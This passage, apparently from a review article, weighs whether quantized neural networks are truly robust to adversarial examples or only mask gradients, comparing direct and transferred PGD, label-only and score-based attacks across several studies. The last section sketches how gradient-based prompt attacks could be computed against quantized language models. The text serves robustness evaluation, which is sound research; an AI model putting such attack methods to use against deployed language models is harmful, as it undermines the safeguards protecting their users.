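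The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tanh, since it included no full-precision tanh network. It also doesn't establish Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the tanh network is less robust than the full-precision one. The tanh network did worse under the transferred attack, but the best attack on it still left 61.57% accuracy, compared with 50.51% for the full-precision network. An attack that replaced the slopes of both the tanh and the quantizer might settle the question.

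### Mixed results at 2 to 4 bits

Masking at these precisions can also occur without a tanh. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) studied universal perturbations, each designed to fool a network on many images. They rounded most weights and activations of a ResNet-18 to 2, 3 or 4 bits, using clipping to limit the range. On CIFAR-10, perturbations computed on the quantized networks caused errors on 54% to 63% of images, while those computed on the full-precision network caused errors on at least 67%. Quantization made little difference on SVHN. They attribute the CIFAR-10 result to gradient masking, but they didn't try another surrogate or rescale the logits, so the cause could be either the STE or a saturated loss.

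Other low-bit networks were easy to attack. In tests by Bernhard and colleagues, an iterative STE attack broke 2-bit and 4-bit CIFAR-10 networks as thoroughly as full-precision ones. The CIFAR-10 version of the *EMPIR* ensemble included two low-precision networks, with 2-bit activations and 2-bit or 4-bit weights, but they didn't protect it from the PGD attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports a more recent result that it treats as robustness but that looks like masking. Under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.03, networks without adversarial training had an accuracy of 3.2% at full precision, 8.3% after PTQ and 52.6% after QAT. Both quantized networks contain rounding, so its zero derivative doesn't explain the 44-point gap between them. The paper says that low precision distorts gradients and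 so weakens pixel attacks, which describes masking rather than a lack of adversarial examples. It doesn't report the obvious check of transferring the full-precision network's PGD examples to the QAT network.

Guesmi and colleagues did transfer adversarial patches, small areas of an image that the attacker can change without limit. Patches made for a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled a full-precision ResNet-56 on 84% of images and a 2-bit ResNet-56 on 75%. The 2-bit network is not immune to attack, but this result doesn't measure its robustness to small perturbations, because patches can be conspicuous.

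### A direct check at 8 bits

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran the missing check on 8-bit networks that decode EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The networks were trained to identify which of four movements a person was imagining. The data came from nine people, and the researchers trained each network three times with different random seeds. Their PGD attack used 20 steps and five random restarts, with STE gradients for the quantized networks.

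The table gives the results for one of the two architectures, EEGNet, at a limit of 0.005 on the standardized signal.

| Network | No attack | Direct PGD | PGD transferred from full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% | – |
| 8-bit, PTQ | 57.42% | 22.57% | 22.78% |
| 8-bit, QAT | 57.45% | 22.52% | 22.70% |

If the quantized networks' gradients were misleading, perturbations computed on the full-precision network should have worked better against the quantized networks than perturbations computed on the quantized networks themselves. They worked very slightly worse. The reverse transfer tests the surrogate gradient even more directly. Perturbations computed through the quantized networks reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 22.92% and 22.89%, compared with 22.83% for an attack using the exact gradient. Using the STE weakened the attack by less than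 a tenth of a percentage point.

The input gradients of the full-precision and quantized networks were also nearly the same. Rehman and Shafique measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For EEGNet it was 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. A network with half its weights removed had a cosine of 0.921, or about 23 degrees, and perturbations transferred less well to and from it, so the measurements were sensitive enough to detect a change in the gradients.

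These comparisons can't detect a fault that the full-precision and quantized networks share, such as a saturated loss. Two other checks make it less likely that the attack was weak. In a pilot experiment, PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps gave the same average accuracy, and on the full test set PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at every perturbation limit. The results cover only two small architectures on one dataset, at a precision where rounding errors are small.

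### Simulated and native 8-bit inference

The attacks in *AERIAL* ran on a floating-point simulation, using the fake quantization common in QAT. A deployed network runs on integer arithmetic, usually in software with no backward pass. The two can round intermediate sums differently, for example, and a few of these differences could change a prediction.

Rehman and Shafique therefore loaded the PTQ networks from one training run onto a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI on devices. EEGNet's accuracy under PGD was 27.58% in simulation and 27.78% on the device, and the predictions matched on 97.8% of the attacked inputs. For the second architecture, ShallowConvNet, they matched on 95.0%. An attacker can therefore compute perturbations in simulation and use them on the device. However, the software ran some operations at full precision, including one of EEGNet's convolutions, so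 the test wasn't fully native.

### Microcontrollers and attacks that don't fit

By contrast, Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, studied networks for microcontrollers, the cheap, low-power chips in sensors and appliances, and found 8-bit networks generally more robust than 16-bit and full-precision ones. They ran no gradient attack directly on the quantized networks, arguing that the STE can't handle a format in which the number of fractional bits varies within the network. This objection is weak because changing the number of fractional bits only changes the step size, and the STE works with any step size. Their white-box attacker also knows all the scaling factors, and so could build a simulation like the one in *AERIAL*.

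They used attacks that need only the network's outputs and also transferred perturbations from the full-precision network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks, and Boundary and GeoDA use only the predicted label.

| Attack | Full precision | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (max-norm) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
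| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

The 8-bit network looks robust only to direct Square Attack and ZOO, which both rely on changes in the output scores. ZOO's average perturbation was zero, so it failed without changing the images. The 8-bit format probably explains this. If the output probabilities have 256 levels, they change in steps of about 0.004, and an attack that depends on smaller changes can't detect them. Label-based attacks don't need to detect those changes, and they succeeded. Costa and Pinto acknowledge that the results for Square Attack and ZOO show gradient masking, but the masked gradient here is one that an attacker estimates from outputs, which doesn't involve the STE.

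They also argue that quantization moves images further from the decision boundary. Their evidence is that the Boundary attack's perturbations averaged 1.38 in $\ell_2$ length on the 8-bit network and 0.19 at full precision. But the transferred AutoAttack perturbations averaged only 0.17 and still reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. Most images therefore had much smaller adversarial perturbations that the Boundary attack did not find.

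Another of their measurements conflicts with *AERIAL*. They converted the quantized CIFAR-10 networks back to floating point and compared their gradients with the original network's. The cosine was 0.00 at both 8 and 16 bits, meaning the gradients were perpendicular. This is hard to reconcile with how little rounding to 16 bits changes a network, and the 16-bit network's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the original's. The zero may therefore come from a measurement error. On a third dataset, of diseased coffee plants, the cosine was 0.99.

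In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked an 8-bit network on a device without using its gradients or scores. They recorded the labels it predicted for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a full-precision copy to imitate it. The copy agreed with the original on about 83% of images. PGD perturbations computed on the copy, with a limit of 8/255, cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

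Huckelberry and colleagues call the attack's effectiveness specific to quantized hardware. But the same procedure cut a full-precision network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, almost as large a drop as in the quantized network. Only the comparison with other attacks differs, because Square Attack and ZOO work well at full precision and badly at 8 bits. Huckelberry and colleagues also suggest that conventional attacks may be unsuited to quantized hardware and may make it look more secure than it is. That explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that quantized networks are unusually robust or unusually vulnerable.

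### Quantized language models

An attacker who has the weights of a language model in the W4A16 format can compute the exact gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. The attacker must still use that gradient to choose tokens, but this is equally hard at full precision.

The W8A8 and W4A4 formats also round the activations, so the attacker needs a surrogate. A quantized key-value cache can have a similar effect even if the other activations stay at 16 bits. Earlier tokens influence later ones only through their keys and values, so rounding them blocks the exact gradient from the output to every token except the last. Gradient attacks on prompts often use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens and then test each candidate on the model, so an inaccurate surrogate may hurt them less than it hurts PGD.

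*Securing LLMs in the Wild* bases its warning about masking on the zero derivative of rounding, not on measured gradients or a comparison of direct and transferred attacks. The survey also claims that rounding amplifies adversarial perturbations in language models, but Lin and colleagues measured this only in image classifiers. The design of *AERIAL* would also work for language models. A researcher could compute attacks on a 16-bit model and on its W8A8 or W4A4 version, test each model against both sets of attacks, and check whether the quantized model resists attacks computed on it better than those transferred from the 16-bit model.
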